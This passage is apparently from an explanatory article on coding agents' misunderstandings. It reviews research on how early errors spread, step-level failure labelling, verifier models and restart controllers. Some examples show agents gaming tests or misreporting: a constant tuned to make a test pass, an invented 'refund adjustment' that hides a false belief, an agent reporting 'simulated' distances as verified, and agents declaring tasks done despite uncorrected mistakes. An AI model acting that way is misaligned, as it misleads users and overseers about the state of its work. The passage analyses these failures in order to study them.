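In another example, a database stores two identifiers for each work ticket, one for the database itself and one for the ticketing service, and the agent passes the wrong one to the function that updates the ticket. DAPLab observes that agents can fail to understand a data structure even when they created it themselves. DAPLab doesn't report how often each of the nine patterns occurred.

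DAPLab contrasts ordinary bugs, which crash or display an error, with the silent failures it found in these applications. But silence is not a reliable sign of a misunderstanding. When a journal app failed to generate a summary, its code hid the error, so the user saw only a "Generating…" message that never went away. The agent may still have understood what the button was for. Conversely, the physics program's wrong design was a misunderstanding, but it caused large test errors from the start.

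### Three hard cases

An agent can read a vague request reasonably and still misunderstand it, because a misunderstanding is a false belief, not necessarily a careless one. It helps to ask what the user would have answered if the agent had raised the question before starting. If the investor would have said at once that "return" meant money made, the agent misunderstood. If the investor had never thought about the difference, the agent didn't get a settled wish wrong but made a choice on the investor's behalf, which the investor may or may not like.

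Users also change their minds. Suppose the investor asks for returns based on price alone, then sees the report and decides to include dividends, the cash payments companies make to shareholders. The agent's belief was true when it wrote the code. It misunderstands only if it keeps leaving dividends out because it has not grasped the new request. In a conversation log, both situations can look like a developer correcting an agent. Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction when they see what an agent has produced, so some episodes labelled as misread intent in their study may be changes of mind.

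A number tuned to pass tests, like the 0.27 in the physics program, is harder to classify. Suppose a test requires a return of zero for the stock that split, and the agent makes the program double the final price of any stock whose price has halved. The test passes, and so does the older test of a rise from 100 to 110. But if a stock really loses half its value, the program reports a return of zero.

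The agent misunderstood the subject if it believed that a halved price always means a split, and it gamed the test if it knew better and only wanted to pass. The code is the same either way. The trajectory may contain reasoning that reveals which happened, but it may also show that the agent never considered whether the rule was true. Asking the agent afterward gives only weak evidence, because it may construct its answer from the code in front of it. A test with a stock that really lost half its value would expose the error in any of these cases. Explaining the subject to the agent would help only if it had misunderstood.

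### What makes a misunderstanding deep

People often call a misunderstanding deep or shallow, and one thing they may mean is how close the false belief is to the purpose of the work. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes a writer who wants to improve the look of a letter, decides to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, and so changes a formatting command in the file. A printout will show whether the command worked. It can also show whether block paragraphs look better, but only if the writer judges it against the original aim. If the letter's real problem is its tone, even that check will miss it.

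Another difference is how much other work depends on the belief. If the returns program only displays its results, correcting the formula means changing one calculation. If the investor has also used those results to rank stocks and sell the worst performers, correcting the formula will not undo the sales. Some corrections also require more redesign than others. The delivery agent had to compare a different amount with 100 euros, while the physics agent had to reorganize its calculation.

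A misunderstanding can also stay hidden for a long time because few inputs expose it. The returns program gives correct answers until one of the stocks splits. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) uses the term "latent failures" for decisions whose harmful effects lie dormant until particular circumstances trigger them. Reason was writing about people such as designers and managers in industries where accidents can be disastrous, but the description also fits software.

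These differences do not always occur together. The shop's tax error affects a single comparison and would take a minute to correct, yet it could go unnoticed for years. Bugs vary in the same ways. A wrong sign in a function that the whole program uses can do more damage, and take more work to fix, than a misunderstanding about one rarely used report.

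## How an early misunderstanding spreads through later work

The damage a misunderstanding does depends largely on how much later work relies on it. A coding agent puts its beliefs into plans, notes, code and tests, and later reads these back as part of the project. A false belief can therefore outlast the reasoning that produced it. This is clear in individual runs, but it is harder to measure how often one mistake causes the next, because a difficult task can produce many unrelated mistakes.

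### How an assumption comes to look like a fact

Suppose the agent that added free delivery to the online shop also writes in its notes file that order totals exclude tax. Its only evidence is the name of a field, but it leaves that out of the note. In a later session, the owner asks for a monthly report of the sales tax due. The agent reads the note and calculates the tax as 20 percent of the totals. In a month with 10,000 euros of goods, the totals come to 12,000 euros because they include tax, so the report shows 2,400 euros of tax instead of 2,000.

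The owner replies that the bookkeeper's figure is 2,000. This is evidence against the note, but the agent can also explain the difference without changing the note. It sees that the shop paid some refunds that month, blames them, and subtracts a "refund adjustment" of 400 euros to make the report match. The next month the shop sells 15,000 euros of goods and owes 3,000 euros of tax, but the report shows 3,200. By now the delivery rule, the tax report and the tests for both depend on the false belief, and the adjustment has hidden the clearest sign of it, as the constant 0.27 did in the physics program.

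*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases of this kind among 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the finished work to the project's history.

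In another run, a Gemini model received the message "sudo: not found", which means that sudo, a program for running commands as administrator, isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder the user wanted. It created a folder elsewhere and set the access rules there. When it checked the rules, they were in place, but on the wrong folder.

An unverified assumption about the task or the environment was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 30.7 percent of the runs. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In 24 percent of the runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem after the run could no longer be saved, and these repairs took up 39 percent of all wasted steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai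 and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent doing database work that assumed every table had a column called "created_at" and kept inventing similar column names instead of questioning the assumption.

### Errors in a model's own history

Long tasks would often fail even if mistakes never spread. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p*ᵗ. At 99 percent per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37 percent. A mistake spreads only if it lowers *p* for later steps.

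Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in a model's earlier answers make its later ones less accurate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so one wrong total did not automatically make all later turns wrong. They then rewrote the conversation to plant errors in the model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long conversations but not with the planted errors.

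Models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging for coding agents, most of which now use such models, but the result may not carry over to them. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. A coding agent usually has to refer back, because its earlier answers are the code it is extending. The experiment also planted wrong sums rather than false beliefs about a task.

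*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) covers a situation closer to a misread request. In simulated conversations, 15 models received the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several. On average, they performed 39 percent worse when the tasks came in pieces. The models often made assumptions in the early turns, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily.

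Newer models still have this problem, though to different degrees. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Giving the task in pieces lowered scores by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether the models' own earlier answers were responsible, they replaced each one with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and asked for the final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that required commands to other programs but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier answers contained useful code.

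Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which the piecemeal version had done worse and replaced one earlier answer at a time. Replacing a single answer turned failure into success in 48.4 percent of the 157 conversations graded pass or fail. That figure overstates the effect of the answers, because each conversation had about six chances to succeed and repeated runs did not always give the same result. In a smaller test with one model, replacing an answer raised scores by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. One early answer can therefore make a conversation fail, but erasing the whole history also removes good work.

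### Mistakes that stay in the code

When a new conversation starts, the agent's old answers are gone but its code remains. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied this with 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent worked through each chain on its own code, with a new conversation for every request. Hidden tests checked the result after each request, but the agent never learned the outcome. The ten models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are close to the current state of the art.

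On average, the models completed 95 percent of requests taken one at a time but only 51 percent of chains. This gap does not show that mistakes spread. If each request independently had a 95 percent chance of success, a model would complete 20 in a row only 36 percent of the time. The models completed 39 percent of chains without a miss, close to that 36 percent, and repaired some of the other chains before the end.

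Cuadron and Gupta give better evidence in a separate comparison. They looked at requests that came directly after an unnoticed mistake and counted only failures of the new request's own tests, not failures left over from before. These requests failed on average 18 percentage points more often than requests on code that had passed its checks. Some of that gap arose because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, so the researchers also gave agents the same requests on the original developers' code. The failure rate was still 9 to 19 points higher on the code with the mistake.

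When the agents' earlier work had passed all its checks, the next request succeeded only about one percentage point less often than on human code, so AI authorship alone was not the cause. When an agent received an outside message that verification had failed and then fixed its mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than on code that had passed all its checks.

These experiments show that uncorrected errors cause later ones, but the errors were of many kinds. The most common cause for nearly all the models was breaking a feature unrelated to the request, which may be a bug or a misunderstanding of the existing system. The hidden tests also check fixed behavior rather than the user's intent, so a series of changes based on misunderstanding what the user wanted could pass them all.

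### TRAVERSE: what happens after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) present the largest step-by-step study of agents' mistakes. They analyzed 2,518 trajectories: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench (where agents fix reported problems in real software projects), and 102 from a set of biology data analyses. They also released 1,423 of these as TRAVERSE, a benchmark for testing whether other models can find the mistakes.

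A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions. The agent had to make a decision that changed something, not just read a file. The decision had to be wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it had to lead away from any route that could still solve the task. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The two usually agreed on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and on which step it was (kappa 0.73), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

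The agents made an identifiable first mistake in 1,122 runs. In 69.5 percent of these, the agent did not solve the task. In 38.5 percent, its written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6 percent it kept acting or declared the task done without correcting it. All three occurred together in only 13.7 percent of the runs, a combination Rahman and colleagues call a "failure signature". Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so after an error message, and they caught it without one in only about one run in seven.

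Two language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type and judged whether each was a root fault, meaning a fresh error, or a consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the largest group at 45.1 percent, but only 35 percent of them were root faults. Reasoning errors, such as false assumptions and misread goals, made up 10.8 percent of all mistakes, and 69 percent of them were root faults. The share of root faults fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. An engineer who counts visible errors may therefore spend most of their time on consequences. The sorting is less certain than the location of the first mistakes, because the two models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were root faults, with a kappa of 0.64.

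The results differed a good deal between fixing software projects and working at the command line:

| | Software projects (SWE-bench) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs that ended on a step labeled correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |
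| Failed runs with no single first mistake | 50% | 43% |

Agents on software projects overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases, yet they solved most of those tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback from tests, because a failing test reveals the error even when the agent has missed it, and a passing test confirms the repair. Agents working at the command line usually noticed that something was wrong but rarely fixed it. In each setting, agents that noticed their mistake and agents that did not had recovery rates within two percentage points of each other. Noticing a problem may not help much if the agent doesn't know which of its beliefs caused it.

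The higher recovery rate on software projects depends on having suitable tests. SWE-bench tasks come from projects with existing tests, and the faults concern behavior that a test can check. The shop owner's tax rule had no such test, so the lower Terminal-Bench rate may be a better estimate for that kind of work, although Terminal-Bench tasks differ from it in many other ways.

### What the TRAVERSE figures do not show

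In software projects, a wrong step was more than 13 times as likely after another wrong step as after a correct one. Hard tasks alone could produce this pattern, even if no error caused another. Suppose that 95 percent of runs involve easy tasks, where each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the other 5 percent involve hard tasks, where the chance is 50 percent. If all runs are equally long and these chances don't depend on earlier steps, a step would be wrong about 37 percent of the time after a wrong step and 2 percent of the time after a correct one, across all runs.

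The same confusion affects programs that try to predict whether an agent will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only which task is harder scores 0.90, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, even though it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In comparisons between attempts at the same task by the same model, predictors that saw only the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Comparing repeated attempts in a similar way would show how much of the pattern in TRAVERSE comes from difficulty.

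Another limit is that about 43 percent of the failed runs had no single first mistake. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as gradual failures, built up from several weak decisions, but some may instead be misunderstandings that the labeling rule excludes. Under that rule, a decision counts as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so a run could fail because of a reasonable but false belief without containing any step an annotator would mark. The delivery agent's reading of the field "total", for example, might well pass as reasonable. Researchers also disagree about whether the first marked mistake determines a run's outcome.

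In the two computing settings, 84.1 percent of failed runs ended on a step labeled correct (the caption of the matching figure gives 83.5 percent). That share includes runs with no marked mistake, which automatically end on a correct step because they have no incorrect ones. Among failed runs with a marked mistake, the published numbers imply a share of roughly 70 percent. That is still high, so the last step of a run is weak evidence of whether the work is right.

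The runs are also getting old. Those in the two computing settings came from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models may recover more often, but Cuadron and Gupta found that the best current ones still leave most of their mistakes in place. Across the ten models, agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed during a chain.

### Judges, and a small model trained to find mistakes

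When an agent's first mistake goes unnoticed, another model could look for it. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to read failed runs and name the step where each first went wrong. On software projects, the share of exact answers ranged from 7.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 did best, with 32.3 percent. Many answers were close, however. On software projects, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9 percent of runs but came within three steps in 48.7 percent. That could be close enough for a person who will read that part of the record anyway.

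The judges did better when they only had to decide whether a run contained a mistake, but they made different kinds of errors. On software projects, GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the flawed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent of the flawed runs.

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own verifier, Scout, on 1,904 labeled runs. Scout has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It first learned to imitate written explanations of the correct labels, then trained with a numerical reward for its own judgments. The reward had to account for most steps being correct. Averaging the share of correct steps that Scout recognized and the share of wrong steps that it caught would have given it 0.5 for approving everything. The researchers multiplied the two shares instead, so that approving everything or rejecting everything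 scored zero. This product made up 70 percent of the reward on flawed runs, and the rest depended on Scout's verdict on the whole run.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, and that it could still locate them in biology runs, although it was not trained on biology. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 81.8 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2 percent. On SWE-bench, the gain was smaller, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent. Choosing with Gemini 3.0 Flash instead gave 77.4 percent, a difference of three tasks out of 500.

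Choosing among attempts helps only if at least one of them is right, so it cannot fix a misreading of the request that every attempt shares. Scout also evaluates a run from the task description and the record of the agent's actions, so it cannot use facts that only the user knows.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

An agent can often correct a false belief from what it has already seen. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for missed chances to do this in 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. For each run, they traced the earliest fault that led to the failure, then checked whether anything in the record contradicted it before the run ended and whether any agent acted on the contradiction.

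In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the record contained contradicting evidence. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. For example, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response completely removed the original fault. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Going back to an earlier saved state would often have failed for the same reason. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan, task description or stopping rule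 that the agents would have followed again.

This agrees with TRAVERSE that noticing a problem rarely leads to a repair, but the evidence is weaker. A language model did all the labeling, and no people labeled the same runs to check it. Most of the tasks were answering questions, not writing software. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent used contradicting evidence and succeeded. Agents in general may therefore ignore evidence much less often than the 72 percent found here.

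Zhao and colleagues found error signals about equally often in failed runs (72 percent) and successful ones (74 percent). But agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92 percent of the successful runs and only 37 percent of the failed ones. Successful agents also made errors, and 71 percent of the successful runs included a recovery from at least one. Paying attention to error signals probably helps, although easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to understand.

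Wang, Wen and colleagues agree less well with TRAVERSE on when the trouble starts, placing the fault 18 percent of the way through a typical run. In TRAVERSE, the typical first mistake on a command-line task came at step 7, in failed runs with a median length of 24 steps. On software projects it came at step 14 of 23. The difference is probably due in part to how each study defines the start. Wang, Wen and colleagues counted a wrong assumption in the plan, and in 37 of 88 runs they dated the fault earlier than the step that human annotators had called decisive. TRAVERSE counts only a decision that changes something, and an agent may read code for many steps before it edits any.

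An agent may also fail to look for contradicting evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared search agents given a wrong hypothesis with agents given none. Depending on the model, the wrong hypothesis led agents to retrieve less evidence against it, to open less of what they retrieved, or to answer wrongly even after opening it. These failures need different remedies, because a reminder to read the evidence carefully doesn't help an agent that never retrieved it. In the shop example, an agent that believes totals exclude tax may never think to open a receipt.

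### Fixation in people

People also hold on to a first diagnosis while evidence against it builds up, which accident researchers call a fixation error. This happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument made the system appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They attributed the high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve to a leak they already knew about. More than two hours passed before the crew closed a backup valve, shortly after a supervisor from the next shift arrived.

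Like the refund adjustment in the shop, the operators' explanation of the hot pipe accounts for one awkward fact and leaves the main belief unchanged. The case illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how often operators fixate. Psychologists have also studied the failure to look for contradicting evidence. In the most famous puzzle they have used, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and must discover it by proposing other triples. Many propose only triples that fit their first guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses this puzzle to study how language models choose what evidence to look for.

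*Ask WhAI* (2025) offers a closer comparison, with language models playing doctors who shared a patient's record. Early notes in the record strongly influenced later reasoning, even when later evidence contradicted them. Hiding those notes reduced the effect. The simulated doctors revised their conclusions most reliably when a moderator or a prompt made them address a contradiction directly.

The new supervisor at Three Mile Island had the advantage of not having spent two hours acting on the wrong diagnosis. A new agent session may not have the same advantage, because it starts from the code and notes that earlier sessions left. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted agents on faulty code without telling them anything was wrong, it did not help.

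## What a misunderstanding costs to find and to undo

Finding a misunderstanding takes time, as does redoing the work that depends on it, and the misunderstanding may do harm in the meantime. Software engineers often claim that this time and harm increase steeply the longer an error goes unnoticed. The claim dates from the 1970s, and the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Coding agents also make redoing the work faster relative to finding the error, because they can rewrite a great deal of code in an hour, but somebody still has to realize that the code is wrong.

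### A simple cost model

Suppose an agent builds a program one component at a time. It misunderstands something while writing component 5, and the user notices after component 35. If 60 percent of the 30 components written since then depend on the false belief, the agent has to rework those 18 and component 5, for a total of 19. An isolated bug in component 5 would need one repair. If the user had noticed after component 10, the agent would have had to rework only 4 components. The total would also be 4 if the user noticed after component 35 but only 10 percent of the later components depended on the belief.

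If component 5 contains only a bug, later components that use it usually need no changes, because the agent wrote them for a component that works as described, and fixing the bug makes component 5 match that description. With a misunderstanding, the description is wrong and the agent has written the later components to match it, so they usually need changes too. But later code may contain workarounds for a bug, which then also need removing, and a misunderstanding may affect only one function, as the free delivery rule did at first.

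The number of components helps estimate the rework, but not the time needed to find the error or the harm it does. If the agent takes 10 minutes to rework each component, all 19 take a little over three hours. If the user first spent two days working out why the reports looked odd, finding the error took longer than fixing it. If the program sent out wrong invoices for a month, the harm may outweigh the time spent on both. The amount of rework depends on how much was built on the mistaken belief, the time to find the error depends on how clearly it shows, and the harm depends on how many people use the results and for how long.

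### The claim that late errors cost 100 times as much

In 1976, the software engineer Barry Boehm made the best-known version of the claim that errors cost more to fix later in a project, and he developed it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He compared the cost of fixing an error in a project's requirements (its statement of what the software should do) at different stages. His data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For the larger projects, the cost on his curve rises about a hundredfold even before delivery.

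Boehm and Basili (2001) were more cautious in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design. They explained that they had added "often" because of newer evidence. For small, noncritical systems, the ratio was closer to 5 to 1. Good architecture could reduce the ratio even in large, critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules. Such a design lowers the share of the 40 components that depends on any one belief.

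Much of the other support for the claim is weak. Many articles cite a chart from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but according to the newsletter Computer Things, Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for the study behind it and found that it does not exist. A NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the increase in three ways, one of which used a hypothetical project. The study assumed a large, complex system similar to a spacecraft, and it also listed nine earlier sources. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, checked the nine and found that only Boehm's book used real project data. They could not check Boehm's curve because the original studies had not published their data points, and two of those studies did not make clear whether "cost" meant hours or money.

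Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time with a stopwatch tool and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it dealt with, so the figures include the work of finding a defect as well as fixing it. These are the median times in minutes:

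| Phase in which the defect arose | First review in that phase | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases is close to a hundredfold. Even among the slowest tenth of requirements defects, the time rose only from at least 42 minutes at the first review to at least 126 in system testing. The only statistically significant difference was a threefold increase, from 8 to 24 minutes, for defects that arose in planning and remained until unit testing.

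The requirements row is the most relevant to misunderstandings. It has the largest increase in the table, about two and a half times, but fixing times varied so widely that the increase was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The data are therefore strong evidence against a huge increase in these projects, but a moderate one remains possible when developers have misunderstood what to build.

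Boehm and Menzies also measured different things. Boehm's claim covers errors found after delivery, while the data from Menzies's 171 projects end before delivery. The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all used the Team Software Process, a method with reviews at every stage. Developers removed 44 percent of defects before coding began, which may have kept the worst defects from spreading. Even very minor problems could count as defects, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

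A study of typical defects can miss a few that take far more work to fix. Boehm and Basili estimate that 20 percent of defects cause about 80 percent of avoidable rework. They name hastily specified requirements and designing only for the normal case as the two major sources of that rework. Both describe the delivery agent's request fairly well. The work needed to fix most defects could stay flat while a small number of misunderstood requirements came to need much more.

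Looking for errors early takes effort too. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* observes that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but willing to try running software. An agent may produce a first running version within minutes. Boehm and Menzies both measured delay in project phases, and an agent can go through all of those phases in one session, so their figures don't transfer directly. For agents, the amount of work built on a belief is a more sensible measure than the number of phases that have passed.

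### Measuring when a run is lost

An agent may also keep working long after it has lost any real chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured when this happens. They restored agents to many points in failed runs, let them continue repeatedly from each one and counted how often they succeeded.

They call the resulting success rate the prefix value. Let *h* be the history of a run up to some step, including the task, the agent's actions and everything it saw. V(*h*) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from *h* with the steps it has left. V starts at the agent's normal success rate on the task and is zero at the end of a failed run. The drop in V from one step to the next measures how much that step reduced the agent's chances, and an improvement counts as a negative drop. Over a whole failed run,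 the drops add up to the starting value.

The researchers restored a point in a run by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project and checking that the outputs and files matched. They then let the agent continue from that point between 8 and 32 times with different random choices, and scored each result with the task's own tests. A full curve of V for one run took 331 continuations on average.

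The curve yields two points at which someone might intervene:

- **The point of no return** is the earliest step from which V stays low for the rest of the run. At each measured point, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence range has to be no higher than 0.15. With 24 continuations, that means none may succeed. The agent may still have a small chance after this point.
- **The restart point** is the earliest step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the steps that remain, has a success rate at least 0.10 higher than V. If a new attempt would succeed half the time and continuing would succeed 30 percent of the time, the agent should start again.

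A run's restart point can differ a good deal from the point where continuing becomes hopeless. A run may reach its restart point while it still has a fair chance of success, because a new attempt would have a better chance. Late in a run, continuing may be hopeless, but a new attempt may have too few steps left to be worth starting.

Shen and colleagues also distinguish sudden from gradual failure. In a "cliff", a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss. In "erosion", the loss is spread over more steps. In one case of erosion, an agent working on SymPy, a program for algebra, wrongly concluded at step 7 that a function called cancel() was producing invalid numbers. It still succeeded in 20 of 32 continuations from that step. Continuing to act on the false belief did much more damage than forming it, and by step 28 the agent had passed the point of no return.

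The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and had at most 100 steps per attempt. It tried each of 150 SWE-bench tasks eight times, solving 77 every time and 28 never. The researchers studied failures on the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times, because those were the only tasks where a run could plausibly have either succeeded or failed. They obtained curves for 47 failed runs, of which 17 showed cliffs and 30 showed erosion.

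The largest drop in the agent's chances of success typically came 28 percent of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. It usually came at a harmless step, such as reading a file. In most runs, then, stopping the agent there would have discarded only a few minutes of reading and little or no code.

### A wrong turn at step 6

The clearest example is the task matplotlib-25960, about a bug in a Python charting library. The library ignored the spacing that users had set between subfigures, which are separate panels within one figure. The agent confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the code of the SubFigure class, which represents such a panel. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from that point.

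At step 6 the agent decided that a different class, GridSpec, must handle the spacing, and it searched for that class's file. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The agent had misunderstood the existing code and turned to the wrong part of the system 17 steps before it made its first edit.

Shen and colleagues asked four language models to read the record and mark the first mistake. Three chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, OpenAI's o3, chose step 49, where the agent ran a test that passed. A human annotator chose step 20. All three steps came well after the collapse, and if a person had intervened at any of them, the agent would already have followed the wrong idea for at least 11 steps.

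Two other measurements complicate the example. When the researchers let the agent continue from various points with a full 100 steps instead of only those remaining, the largest drop moved from step 6 to step 41. So the wrong turn may have left the agent too few steps to recover, rather than making recovery impossible. This check is fairly noisy because it used only eight continuations per point. The task was also hard for this agent from the start. When the researchers restarted the agent from scratch at step 6, it succeeded in one of eight attempts.

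### What first-mistake labels measure

The same disagreement appeared across the other runs. Given the instructions from TRAVERSE, the four models marked a first mistake 162 times in the 47 failed runs and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Only 7 of the 162 labels fell within the narrow interval containing the largest drop. Another 67 came before it and 88 after it, including 43 after the point of no return. For 107 labels (66 percent), the measured success rate did not fall at the marked step.

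GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The human annotator marked one in only 1 of 10, but was little better than the models at finding the largest drop, with 2 of 23 labels in the right interval.

Shen and colleagues conclude that these labels do not provide the information needed by a controller, a program that decides whether to stop or restart an agent. Their results support this, but do not show that the labels describe mistakes incorrectly. An agent may make a real mistake that hardly changes V because the agent would usually have corrected it. Someone who wants to know whether the agent's reasoning was sound may still care about that step.

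The comparison is also a stricter test of the labels than it appears. With 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, the method can reliably detect only drops of about 0.3 or more, so some of the steps with no measured drop probably had a small one. In simulations, even the researchers' full procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28 percent of the time. A fairer measure is the share of a run's total loss that occurred within one step of the label. This was 16 percent for the two best models, compared with 4 percent for a step chosen at random, so the labels contain some information about where the agent's chances fell, though not much.

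A more serious limitation is that prefix values work best for locating misunderstandings that an agent makes only sometimes and that an independent test can catch. V compares a step with what the same agent would normally do. If an agent misreads a request every time, its success rate is near zero from the start, so V can't drop at the moment of the misreading. The 28 tasks that the agent never solved may include such misunderstandings, but the study could not locate them. V also depends on tests that check for the right behavior. In the online shop, an agent that gave free delivery to the wrong customers would have passed every available test, and its curve would have stayed near 1.

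### What a restart gains

An occasional misunderstanding is also the kind a restart can fix, because the next attempt may not repeat it. Shen and colleagues first calculated the benefit from their existing data. On the affected tasks, a random run succeeded 44 percent of the time without restarts. Restarting failed runs at their restart points raised this to 57 percent, and restarting them at the point of no return raised it to 53 percent.

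Restarting wherever a model had marked a mistake gave a success rate of 36 to 41 percent, which is worse than never restarting. Many of the marks came too late to leave time for a new attempt, and restarting at others would have stopped runs that were about to succeed. Restarting every run at step 10 also did worse than never restarting, with a success rate of 37 percent.

The 57 percent figure assumes that the controller never interrupts a run that is going to succeed. The researchers could assume this because they already knew which runs had failed and had used a lot of resources to measure their curves. A user watching a live run doesn't know whether it will fail and doesn't have its curve. The result therefore shows how much a good signal would help, but someone still has to find one that takes few resources to obtain.

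The researchers then carried out 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. Restarting succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 45 percent, while continuing the original runs would have succeeded 26 percent of the time. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. The published figures for those runs show no gain, with success rates of about 26 percent for restarting and 27 percent for continuing. In the other 17, restarting roughly doubled the success rate, from 25 to 49 percent, although this gap is probably somewhat too large because the method selects points where the estimate for continuing happens to be low.

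These restarts returned both the agent and the project to their original state. The fresh conversations that Cuadron and Gupta tried left the agent's faulty code in place, and they did not help. Restarting the project also discards all the work so far. Little is lost at step 7, the average restart point, but much more is lost after 35 components.

The study is small and covers a narrow range of agents. Both agent models belong to the Qwen family, used the same simple harness and worked on the same benchmark. The weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results for the labels, but restarts gained only 5 percentage points, and 58 percent of its continuations ran out of steps, compared with 31 percent for the main model. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay because some commands gave different output the second time. All four models whose labels they tested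 came from OpenAI, and only one person labeled runs by hand. Stronger models may abandon a wrong idea more readily, but the study provides no evidence on this.

### Cheap rewriting and slower checking

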